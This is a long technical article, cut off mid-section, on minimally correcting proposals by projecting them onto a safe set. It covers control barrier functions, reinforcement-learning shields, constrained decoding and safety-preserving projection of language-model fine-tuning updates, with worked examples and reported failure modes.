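# Minimal projection onto a safe set: correcting a system as little as possible to make it safe

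## What it means to correct a proposal by projecting it onto a safe set

Minimal projection onto a safe set makes a system follow a safety rule while interfering with it as little as possible. A proposer, which may be a person, a controller or an AI model, suggests an action, a piece of text or a change to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A safety filter checks each proposal before it takes effect. If the proposal is in the safe set, which contains the options that satisfy the rule, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest option in the set. Control engineers use the method in lane keeping and in walking robots. Researchers in reinforcement learning use it on agents that learn by trial and error, and developers of language models use it to force text into a format or to protect a model's safety training during later training.

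Projection is useful because the most capable proposers tend to be the hardest to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on filters for aircraft, cars and spacecraft, includes human pilots as well as neural networks among the unverified proposers. In the tutorial, the filter must first keep the system within its safety constraints and then, as far as that allows, keep its output close to the proposal. Engineers then need to verify only the filter. The proof gets no harder as the proposer grows more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when the proposer changes.

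Without the second aim, staying close to the proposal, a filter could ensure safety while ignoring the proposer. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) discusses a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. A filter that kept both lights red would never break a rule, but no car would get through. The paper's filter, called a shield, instead corrects the controller "only if necessary, and as little as possible". The controller presumably does many useful things that nobody wrote into the safety rules, such as keeping in step with neighbouring lights, and a small change is likely to preserve them. Closeness is therefore a substitute for everything people want from the proposer that the filter has no description of. How good a substitute it is depends on how distance is defined and whether the safe set is right.

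### The nearest safe point

In the simplest case the proposal is a list of numbers u, say two motor commands, and the rule is a single linear inequality, a·u ≥ b. Here a·u means a₁u₁ + a₂u₂. The options that satisfy the rule fill everything on one side of a straight line, a region known as a half-space. The shortest way back to the line is perpendicular to it, and that is the direction of a itself. Adding t times a to the proposal raises a·u by t||a||², where ||a||² is the sum of the squares of a's entries. The proposal falls short by b − a·u, so the step has to be t = (b − a·u)/||a||², or zero if there is no shortfall. The corrected proposal is

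v = u + max(0, b − a·u) a/||a||²

Skaf (2005) gives the same formula, with the inequality the other way round, in example code for Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*.

For example, if a = (1, 2), b = 4 and the proposal is u = (1, 0), then a·u = 1, the shortfall is 3, and ||a||² = 5. The correction is 3/5 of (1, 2), which is (0.6, 1.2), and the result is (1.6, 1.2). This meets the rule exactly, since 1.6 + 2 × 1.2 = 4. The correction has length 3/√5, or about 1.34. Changing only the second number would also work, giving (1, 1.5), but it would take a larger change of 1.5. Changing only the first would take a change of 3.

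The corrected action depends on the units. Suppose we record the second number in units half the size, so that its value doubles. The rule becomes u₁ + u₂ ≥ 4, and the formula adds 1.5 to each number. In the old units, the result is (2.5, 0.75) instead of (1.6, 1.2). The "smallest" correction is now a different action, although nothing physical has changed. Before projecting, somebody therefore has to decide how much a change in one number matters compared with a change in another.

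There may also be more than one nearest point. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, as in a half-space. A nonempty closed set (one that includes its boundary) has exactly one nearest point for every proposal if and only if it is convex (see the reference page *orthogonal and nonorthogonal projection*). Many safe sets are not convex. In the traffic-light example, if the controller proposes green for both roads and no emergency vehicle is coming, the shield may turn either light red, or both. Two of those three options change a single light, so counting changed lights leaves a tie, and Bloem and colleagues just pick one.

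### Three measures of distance

For physical actions, the usual measure is the Euclidean distance used in the example above, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Hobbs and colleagues note that a designer may prefer another measure, such as the total deviation over time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write that filters that move an unsafe action to the closest safe one are widely used in reinforcement learning. The safe set does not need a simple formula. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the filter for a block-stacking task draws 200 candidate actions, keeps those whose learned safety score is above a threshold, and picks the one closest to the original proposal. If no candidate passes, the filter uses an action from a fallback policy trained for safety.

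Language models need a different measure. A model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and before each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. That whole list of probabilities is the proposal. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break a required format to zero and scales up the others until they sum to 1 again. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that this is also a projection, with KL divergence as the distance. For a corrected distribution q and the model's own distribution p, the divergence is

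KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)),

summed over the tokens v. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as q puts weight on tokens that p makes unlikely.

Suppose the model gives probability 0.7 to "The", 0.2 to an opening brace and 0.1 to an opening square bracket, and the format allows only the last two. The feasible mass, the total probability of the permitted tokens, is 0.3. Dividing by it gives the brace 2/3 and the bracket 1/3, so the brace is still twice as likely as the bracket. The divergence of this new distribution q from the model's distribution p is log(1/0.3), about 1.2. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a short proof that no permitted distribution is closer to p. The divergence of any permitted distribution r from p equals its divergence from q plus the logarithm of one over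 the feasible mass. The second term is the same for every r, so the total is smallest when r = q, where the first term is zero.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping p and q here would make the comparison useless, because every permitted distribution gives zero probability to "The" and would therefore be infinitely far away. Even a minimal correction can be large. If the proposal gives permitted outputs a total probability of only one in a thousand, the divergence rises to about 6.9.

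The third measure applies to weights. Further training on new data, known as fine-tuning, can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the data are harmless. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to repair this after the fact. They take a chat model and the base model it came from, subtract one set of weights from the other layer by layer, and treat the difference as marking out the safe directions. They then look at the LoRA update, a fine-tuning change stored as a product of two thin matrices. In layers where the update points too far away from the safe directions, they project it onto them. (They also use a faster formula that only approximates the projection.)

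The distance is the Frobenius norm, which is Euclidean distance with the matrix read as one long list of numbers. If an update has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the safe subspace allows changes only in the first row, the projection keeps (1, 2) and sets the second row to zero. The distance between the original and projected updates is √(3² + 4²) = 5. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same type of projection onto a different set, the updates that leave a layer's outputs on a collection of harmful prompts unchanged or nearly unchanged.

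### Obeying the rule now and being able to obey it later

So far the safe set has been a list of acceptable options, which is not enough when actions have consequences over time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, where the rule is not to hit the wall. The car hasn't hit it yet, so it is in the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this moment. But no braking could stop the car in time, so it is outside the safe set, the states from which the rule can be kept from now on.

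The boundary between the two is easy to work out for a car driving straight at a wall. The car can stop in time if the square of its speed is at most twice its braking deceleration times the distance left. With hard braking of 32 feet per second squared, a car two feet from the wall is safe at up to about 11 feet per second, or just under 8 miles per hour. At 100 miles per hour, it needs about 336 feet to stop. A filter that checked each action only against the constraint set would approve acceleration until the car could no longer avoid the wall.

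The safe set must be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it. Whether a set has this property depends on the available controls, so a car with better brakes has a larger safe set. The filter then allows only actions that keep the state inside the set. A control barrier function can turn this requirement into an inequality on the next action by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary.

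The same gap exists outside physics. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. "Take a bowl" is harmless advice at first, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave two messages later, so the chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start. The gap also appears in constrained decoding, where Reddy and colleagues count a next token as valid only if some completion of the text would satisfy the format, even when the text so far contains no error. For a one-off change to a model's weights, the two sets are the same because time plays no part.

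### Where the safe set comes from and how it can be wrong

A filter only ever has an estimate of the safe set. For AI systems, Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the situations in which a person really comes to harm from those that the AI system infers to be harmful. The filter can act only on the second set. Its estimate of the safe set can include unsafe options or exclude safe ones. Hobbs and colleagues call the corresponding errors of a monitor missed detections and false alarms. False alarms can also be dangerous, because they can lead people to switch the system off. A pilot in the studies of Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, expected pilots to do this after a single needless pull-up.

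Projection is especially vulnerable to the first error because it puts every corrected proposal exactly on the estimated boundary. In the worked example, the result was (1.6, 1.2), which has a score of 4. If the true requirement is 4.2, that action is unsafe, and so is every other corrected action. If the true requirement is 3.8, the filter has moved the proposal further than necessary, and it also changes proposals scoring between 3.8 and 4 that were already safe.

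How likely each error is depends on where the estimate comes from. In control, it usually comes from a physical model, and Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the safe speed at two feet drops from about 11 to 8 feet per second, but the filter still allows speeds between the two. The estimate can also be too small, because for complex systems the methods that compute forward-invariant sets may find one far smaller than the largest that exists.

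A written specification contains only the requirements its writers thought of. Bloem and colleagues list three rules for their crossing: the lights are never both green, both are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never switches directly from one road to the other. A highway light stuck on red forever satisfies all three. The second rule probably also excludes a safe option, since a green light for the ambulance's own road might clear its path.

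Software that enforces a grammar for structured text, which looks exact by comparison, has to translate it into permitted tokens, and errors in translation can block valid output or let invalid output through. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) ran four open-source tools through the official test suite for JSON Schema, a language for describing data formats. Of the suite's 45 categories, XGrammar let invalid output through (under-constrained) in 38 and blocked valid output (over-constrained) in 5. For Outlines, the figures were 8 and 16. These counts describe early 2025 versions and include any category with at least one failure, so they show which kind of error a tool is more prone to, not how often it fails in use. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) notes that some researchers call a constrained-decoding method "minimally invasive" if it blocks no valid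 output that the model could have produced. In this usage, the term describes the set of permitted outputs, not how far a correction moves the proposal.

When nobody can write down the rule for what is safe, designers train a classifier on examples. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested such a classifier in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball that had to get through a maze with a block somewhere in it. Their filter brakes instead of projecting, but it also needs an estimate of what is safe. One version read the compressed description of the camera image that the ball's planner used. That description left out the block, so the filter gave the same verdict to two scenes that differed only in the block's position, even if the ball was about to hit the block in one of them. With the threshold set to let through about 2% of hazardous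 actions, this filter refused 30% of the safe ones and accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels, reduced both errors, refusing 16% of safe actions and accepting 3% of the block hazards. Moving the first filter's threshold could not restore the missing information and only traded one error for the other. When set to let through 0.2% of hazards, it refused 67% of safe actions, and when set to let through 20%, it refused 4%.

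The difference between two models is the least reliable of the five sources. Hsu and colleagues say they assume that subtracting one model from the other isolates something related to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that idea on five open models and found no such separation. Updates along the main directions of the difference had an unusually strong effect whether the training data were harmful or useful. When they mixed harmful examples into mathematics training and then removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. A set built this way can admit harmful changes and exclude useful ones because the directions seem to track how strongly the model responds to training in general.

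Designers working with an estimated safe set have dealt with unsafe proposals in five ways. The first is minimal correction, which moves the proposal to the nearest point of the estimated set. The second is to discard the proposal and switch to a trusted fallback. The third is to choose the correction by its later effects rather than its distance from the proposal. The fourth is to keep a margin, so that corrected proposals land some way inside the estimated boundary. The fifth is to train or prompt the proposer so that the filter seldom has to act.

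## The smallest correction in control: barrier functions and quadratic programs

The theory of minimal correction is most developed in control engineering, where the safe set comes from equations of motion and the safety guarantee is a theorem. The first argument for using it concerns certification. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs and colleagues write that learning systems are often too complex for a rigorous safety proof. A safety filter removes the need for such a proof of the learning system itself by separating safety from performance, which they say lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". They expect filters to speed up the certification of autonomous controllers and to let engineers try new control software on real machines.

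Auto GCAS, which takes over from the pilot of a diving F-16, relies on the same separation. Projection also ensures that the pilot or learned controller keeps as much authority as safety allows. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) aim to "modify an existing controller in a minimal way so as to guarantee safety". The correction grows smoothly from zero as danger approaches, so there is never an abrupt takeover. Their survey lists uses in cars, quadrotors and teams of robots, and shows a simulated two-legged robot crossing stepping stones, where it would fall if it missed a foothold by a few centimetres.

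### From a safe set to a limit on the next action

Control engineers often describe a machine by the equation

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and ẋ is its rate of change. The term f(x) is what the machine does when nobody acts on it, like a car coasting, and g(x)u is the effect of the input u. The designer chooses a function h that is nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

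ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u,

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast h changes with each number in x. Only the last term depends on the input, and it does so linearly.

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary. A filter also needs to know what to do before the boundary. Some earlier methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is safe but far too strict, since a car could then never get closer to a wall than it already is. A control barrier function relaxes this to

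ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Far inside the set h may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

If α(h) is a constant α times h, the proof of forward invariance is short. The quantity e^(αt)h changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which the condition keeps from going negative. So e^(αt)h never drops below its starting value, and h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0). If h starts at or above zero, it therefore stays at or above zero. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also helps if noise pushes the state out of the set, because h is then negative and the condition forces it to rise, bringing the system back toward the set. A car can recover this way after drifting over a lane marking, but the correction can't undo a collision with a wall.

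Many times a second, the filter solves for the input v that minimises ||v − u||² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)v ≥ −α(h). This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in v. With a single constraint and no limits on the input, the solution is the half-space formula from earlier, with a = g(x)ᵀ∇h and b = −α(h) − ∇h·f(x), which now change with the state. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) added performance goals to the same program, with cars as the intended application. Engineers usually relax the performance goal when it conflicts with safety.

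The theorem holds only under several assumptions:

- The functions f and g describe the real machine, and the filter knows its state.
- The function h is valid, meaning that at every state in the set some available input satisfies the inequality.
- The motors or brakes can deliver the corrected input. The closed-form formula assumes that any input is available, however large.
- If the designer adds the machine's limits to the program, the program still has a solution at every state that the machine reaches.
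- The corrected input does not jump as the state changes. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give conditions that ensure this, and also study what happens when the model is slightly wrong.

For a bounded safe set, Ames and colleagues show that the barrier condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If any controller can keep the system in the set, then h satisfies the condition for some α, which is why they call the condition "minimally restrictive". But they prove only that a suitable α exists. A designer has to pick one, and some choices can be much more restrictive than safety requires.

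### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is at distance d from a wall and its driver commands a speed u towards it. Then ḋ = −u. Taking h = d, the barrier condition becomes −u ≥ −αd, or

u ≤ αd.

With α = 0.5 per second and a command of 5 m/s, the limit at 12 m is 6 m/s, so the command passes unchanged. At 6 m, the filter cuts the command to the limit of 3 m/s. The limit equals the command at 10 m, and from then on the distance follows d = 10e^(−0.5t), so the vehicle keeps slowing and never reaches the obstacle. Drivers know this rule as the two-second gap, since u ≤ 0.5d keeps the vehicle at least two seconds from the obstacle at its current speed. Ames and colleagues use a similar time gap as the barrier function for adaptive cruise control.

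A larger α lets the vehicle keep its speed for longer but then requires harder braking. Once the limit applies, the speed is α times the distance, so the vehicle must decelerate at α times its speed.

| α (per second) | Distance at which the filter starts to cut a 5 m/s command | Braking needed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 10 m/s² |

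If the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², it needs 3.1 m to stop from 5 m/s. With α = 2, the filter first acts at 2.5 m, when a crash is already unavoidable. With α = 0.5, it acts at 10 m, about 7 m earlier than necessary. A barrier filter therefore makes each correction as small as possible, but it isn't least restrictive, because it also changes proposals that would have left the vehicle well inside the largest safe set. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, write that industry often rejects these filters because companies spend a lot of time tuning and testing a controller and don't want a filter altering it in normal operation. Schneeberger and colleagues design a filter that stays inactive throughout a chosen region around the operating point.

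The crash at α = 2 comes from a modelling error. The rule treats speed as something the driver can change instantly, when the driver of a real car controls acceleration. If u is an acceleration, it has no immediate effect on ḋ, so a is zero and the closed-form formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. Let s be the speed. The first application gives the speed limit s ≤ αd. The second treats the gap below that limit, αd − s, as a new barrier function and limits how fast it may shrink. The result is a limit on acceleration:

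u ≤ α²d − 2αs.

With α = 2, the filter now starts slowing the 5 m/s car at 5 m and never requires more than about 3.7 m/s² of braking. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² stops in time. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it soon reaches a state where no available input satisfies the inequality, so the program has no solution, although full braking would still stop the car in time.

### Why limited actuators make a valid barrier function hard to find

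Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that published papers often claim safety without checking h. Researchers take a formula for the distance to an obstacle, which is only a candidate barrier function, and cite the theorem as if they had shown that the candidate is valid. The guarantee then amounts to saying that the system is safe if a safe controller exists.

To show what can go wrong, Kim simulated a robot with inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten randomly placed round obstacles. The filter applied the condition twice, as in the car example. Kim ran each setting 100 times, and the table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision for three of the five top speeds tested.

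| α, used in both steps | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

The program failed to find a solution in at most 8% of runs in any setting, so most collisions happened without even that warning. Kim also cautions that the zeros don't prove that those settings are valid.

Robots without inertia never collided, even under a crude rule that only checked the next position. Under the same rule, the robot with inertia collided in 87% to 93% of runs. A demonstration on a robot arm that follows velocity commands is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on cars. Moving obstacles make the problem harder even without inertia. With 20 moving obstacles, a filter reduced the share of runs in which a learned navigation policy collided from 19.4% to 10.8%. Kim attributes the remaining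 collisions to constraints that conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and to the gaps between control steps.

*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that h is valid when the input limits are tight. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that this is because the system may be unable to produce the input that would keep it safe. The designer then has to shrink the set until the system can stay safe from every state in it using inputs it can produce, which means working out in advance which states the whole system can recover from.

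Ames and colleagues describe a construction that takes the limits into account from the start. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest clearance that would ever occur if the vehicle began that manoeuvre now. For a car that can brake at rate B, this gives

h = d − s²/(2B).

This h is valid because under full braking the car loses distance exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so h stays constant. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) uses a related method for vehicles. But for most machines, no such formula exists. A computer then has to simulate the manoeuvre and work out how the result would change with every state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Schneeberger and colleagues instead searched among polynomials for a valid h, and tested the method on a simulated power converter. Such a search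 may return a smaller set than necessary.

The safety guarantee from a valid h depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. At the boundary, the formula for the car requires full braking at rate B. If the real brakes deliver 10% less than B, a car that starts braking at the boundary from 20 m/s hits the wall at about 6 m/s. Projection leads to this situation whenever the driver keeps pushing towards the wall. Robust barrier conditions reduce the risk by reserving some extra distance.

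### False resting points on the boundary

A filter that keeps a system safe can also stop it from ever reaching its goal. In an example from *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (Notomista and Saveriano, 2021), a point in the plane moves with velocity (−6x₁, −x₂) without the filter, which takes it toward the origin from any position. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (0, 3). A point coming straight down from above reaches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4), where its unfiltered velocity is (0, −4). The smallest correction that keeps it out of the obstacle is (0, 4). The corrected velocity is therefore zero, and the point stays there permanently, even though it could go around the obstacle on either side.

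A small nudge doesn't free the point. Suppose it sits on the obstacle slightly to the right of the top, at x₁ = ε. The surface slopes away there, so cancelling the inward part of the velocity leaves a sideways drift of about 4ε away from the top. But the point's own motion pulls it back at 6ε, so it returns. If the pull were weaker than 4ε, the point would slide round the obstacle. A sideways push would help, but near the top it would barely increase h, so the smallest correction doesn't include one. Filters that predict further ahead can make a larger correction to take the point round the obstacle.

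*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), by Reis and colleagues, reported such points in programs that combine safety with a performance goal. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where they occur for plain filters. They assume that the original controller would reach its goal from anywhere and that the inputs have no limits. A false resting point then always lies on the boundary of the safe set, and the uncorrected velocity w there satisfies

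w = δ g(x)G⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇h, with δ < 0.

The matrix G holds the weights that define distance between inputs. At the points where the system gets stuck, it would leave the set without the correction, in exactly the direction that the smallest correction cancels. These points are the same for every α and every valid h that describes the same set, so tuning α or h cannot remove them. They can depend on G when there are several inputs, so the choice of units discussed earlier may also affect where they are.

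For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues show that, leaving aside borderline cases, the number of false resting points is odd, with one fewer stable point than saddles. A stable point traps every path that starts in the region around it, while a saddle traps only the rare paths that lead exactly to it. The example above has a stable point at (0, 4) and saddles at (0.8, 3.6) and (−0.8, 3.6). No safe controller of the usual smooth type can steer around a bounded obstacle to the goal from every starting position, so projection does not cause all of these points. But a single saddle would be enough to satisfy that limit, and the stable point results from this controller and filter together.

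The filtered system can get stuck away from the goal even when there is no obstacle. In another example from Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is a disc with centre (0, 2) and radius √10, and the goal is the origin, well inside it. The original controller reaches the goal by a curved path that can leave the disc. At (3, 3), on the edge, its velocity is (9, 3), which points straight out from the centre. The filter cancels all of this velocity, which makes (3, 3) a resting point, and that point is stable. Choosing a different controller may help, but they also construct a case where every linear controller that would reach the goal without the filter has a stable false resting point with it.

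In three dimensions, the system may never come to rest. Mestres and colleagues place a ball of radius 1 at (2, 0, 0) and let the state spiral in towards the origin, with its second and third coordinates shrinking six times as fast as the first. One filtered path circles forever on the far side of the ball, about 0.92 from the axis through the ball's centre. For systems in the plane, a large enough α rules out such cycles. It also keeps paths from running off to infinity if the boundary of the safe set is bounded. If the boundary is unbounded, escape to infinity may be unavoidable. For any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, there is a safe half-space in which every controller that obeys the rule sends the system to infinity from some starting states. The choice of safe set causes this problem, so correcting proposals differently would not help.

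### When the states that h leaves out misbehave

The function h usually describes only part of the state. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that a filter can keep h nonnegative while the rest of the state grows without limit. Their simplest example has three state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + cx₃.

The rule is x₁ ≥ 0. Without a filter, a standard controller brings all three variables to a target whether c is −1 or 1. The filter applies the barrier condition twice, with rates 2 and 3, which keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ nonnegative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is then also nonnegative, so it can only push x₃ up. With c = −1, x₃ shrinks by itself and settles at its target of 3.75. With c = 1, a positive x₃ grows by itself and could only come down if 3x₁ + x₂ became negative. The filter prevents that, so x₃ grows exponentially while x₁ stays safe.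 Choi and colleagues note that the filter intervenes in this example even when the original controller would have kept x₁ nonnegative, because x₁ was falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

In classical control theory, a system is minimum phase if its remaining state variables settle down when the controller holds the output at zero. Choi and colleagues adapt the idea to filters, which keep h nonnegative rather than at zero. They require that a push in only one direction, of the kind the barrier condition permits, can stabilise the remaining variables. For a linear system with one input, this is possible only if those variables are stable by themselves. If this requirement and some others hold, the theorem guarantees that some input can satisfy the barrier condition and keep the whole state bounded, but not that the smallest correction will do both.

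Choi and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a pole hinged on a moving cart. The pole must stay within 60 degrees of upright. In one version, the original controller uses a motor at the hinge to bring the pole to 55 degrees, but the pole overshoots the limit on the way. The minimal filter prevents this by also pushing the cart. Nothing removes the momentum these pushes add, so the cart drifts away while the pole stays within the limit. When they add a second constraint that brings the cart's position and speed back towards zero, the pole reaches 55 degrees without passing 60 and the cart stays where it was.

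Another version has drag on the cart and no motor at the hinge. A controller designed to stabilise the cart still let it drift when the barrier's rate α was 2 per second, but stabilised it when the rate was 10. This analysis, like that of Mestres and colleagues, assumes unlimited inputs. Real motors have limits, and in Kim's simulations the higher rates led to collisions.

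## The smallest correction in reinforcement learning: shields and permissive filters

At each step of reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. To find out what works, it has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Some of them may cause a crash, and the agent can learn from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed.

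A shield blocks unsafe actions both during and after training. Barrier filters adjust a continuous input, but most shields deal with a finite list of actions, such as the four directions on a grid. For these shields, "minimal" usually means intervening as rarely as possible, rather than changing the proposed action as little as possible.

### Limiting how long a correction lasts

Shields began as add-ons for hardware controllers, such as a traffic light controller that must never switch green directly from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller gives green to the highway. The shield could turn both lights red, which would make the controller's next output, highway green, legal. It could also keep the farm road green, but then highway green would still be illegal at the next step, and the shield would have to overrule the controller again.

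Bloem and colleagues therefore limit how long a correction may last. Their k-stabilizing shield may differ from the controller for at most k consecutive steps, starting when the controller makes a violation unavoidable. At all other times it must copy the controller. Their software tries k = 1 first and raises k until a shield exists. k = 1 is enough for the crossing.

After a correction, the shield cannot determine which legal output the controller should have produced, so it tracks every possibility. It counts a later output as a new error only if it fits none of them. When k is larger than 1, a second error during recovery puts the shield into a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations. This design assumes that errors are rare, which is reasonable for a nearly correct circuit but not for an agent that has just started learning.

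### Computing the permitted actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to learning agents. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose agent opens and closes an inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for three seconds. The construction has four steps:

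1. The designer writes the rules as an automaton, a diagram whose current state records everything about the past that the rules depend on. For the valve, that is how long ago it last moved. Breaking a rule leads to an error state.
2. The designer writes an abstract model of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The model leaves out energy use because it has no bearing on safety.
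3. An algorithm combines the two into a game against an opponent who may pick any outcome that the model allows. It marks the error states as lost, then marks every state from which the opponent can force a lost state whatever the agent does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, which is the safe set of this model.
4. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the opponent picks.

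The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may reopen.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and the agent chooses among them. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives the formula for an agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution. The formula is the same as for constrained decoding, with actions in place of tokens, so the result is again the permitted distribution closest to the original in KL divergence.

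A post-posed shield checks each action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the basic version, the replacement is an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action, chosen without measuring its distance from the original. If the agent provides a ranking of actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones. The ranking also let it learn from several actions in one step, so its success may not be due to better replacements.

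Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties. Correctness means that the agent never breaks the rules and always has at least one permitted action, provided the real environment does only what the model allows. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in the model. To prove minimal interference, they construct an environment that fits everything the agent has observed so far and gives every outcome the model allows a positive probability. Taking the blocked action there would risk a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. A shield based only on the model can't rule out this environment, so it has to block the action.

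Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, likewise define the minimally interfering shield as the one that permits the most. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts every overwritten action as interference. Neither definition depends on how much the replacement action differs from the original.

### A drone beside a building

A small grid shows what minimal interference means. A street is five columns wide, and a building fills column 5. Each second a drone flies one row forward and also moves one column left, stays in its column or moves one column right. (In column 1, moving left has no effect.) A gust may then push it one more column to the right. Solving the game gives these permissions:

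| Column | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 3 | permitted | permitted | blocked |
| 4 | permitted | blocked | blocked |

In column 3, the shield blocks a move to the right, no matter how rare gusts are, because a single gust would then cause a crash. It permits flying straight because, even if a gust pushed the drone next to the building, the drone could still escape to the left. A cautious pilot might want to stay out of column 4 altogether, but a minimally interfering shield can't enforce that.

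Now suppose gusts push the drone two columns, but a calm second always follows. If the model leaves out the calm second, it has to allow a gust every second. A drone in column 4 could then crash even while moving left, so column 4 is unsafe. A drone in column 3 that moves left could end up in column 4, so column 3 is unsafe too. The same reasoning rules out columns 2 and 1, so no shield exists. In a more detailed model that records whether the last second had a gust, columns 1 to 3 are safe. If a gust carries the drone from column 3 to column 4, the drone can return during the calm second.

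The coarse model includes every real outcome, so a shield based on it would be correct, but the shield would also have to guard against outcomes in the model that never occur. The proof of minimal interference holds only relative to the model. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the abstractions that make shields computable in complex environments can also keep the agent from finding its best policy. Their method instead analyses only the states the agent could reach soon, and does so while the agent is still carrying out its latest decision.

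More detailed models quickly become large. Cano and colleagues study rules about speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. They prove that a shield for a rule about the kth derivative may need to remember the last k positions, which means two for acceleration. The number of cases to check therefore grows steeply with k.

### Why a permissive filter need not lower the final reward

Researchers have often assumed that filtering an agent's actions limits how well it can learn to perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this isn't inherent. They start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states outside the failure set in which some policy can stay forever with certainty. An action is safe in state s if every possible next state is in Ω*. A perfect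 filter φ turns a proposal a into an action φ(s, a) such that

1. φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a, and
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

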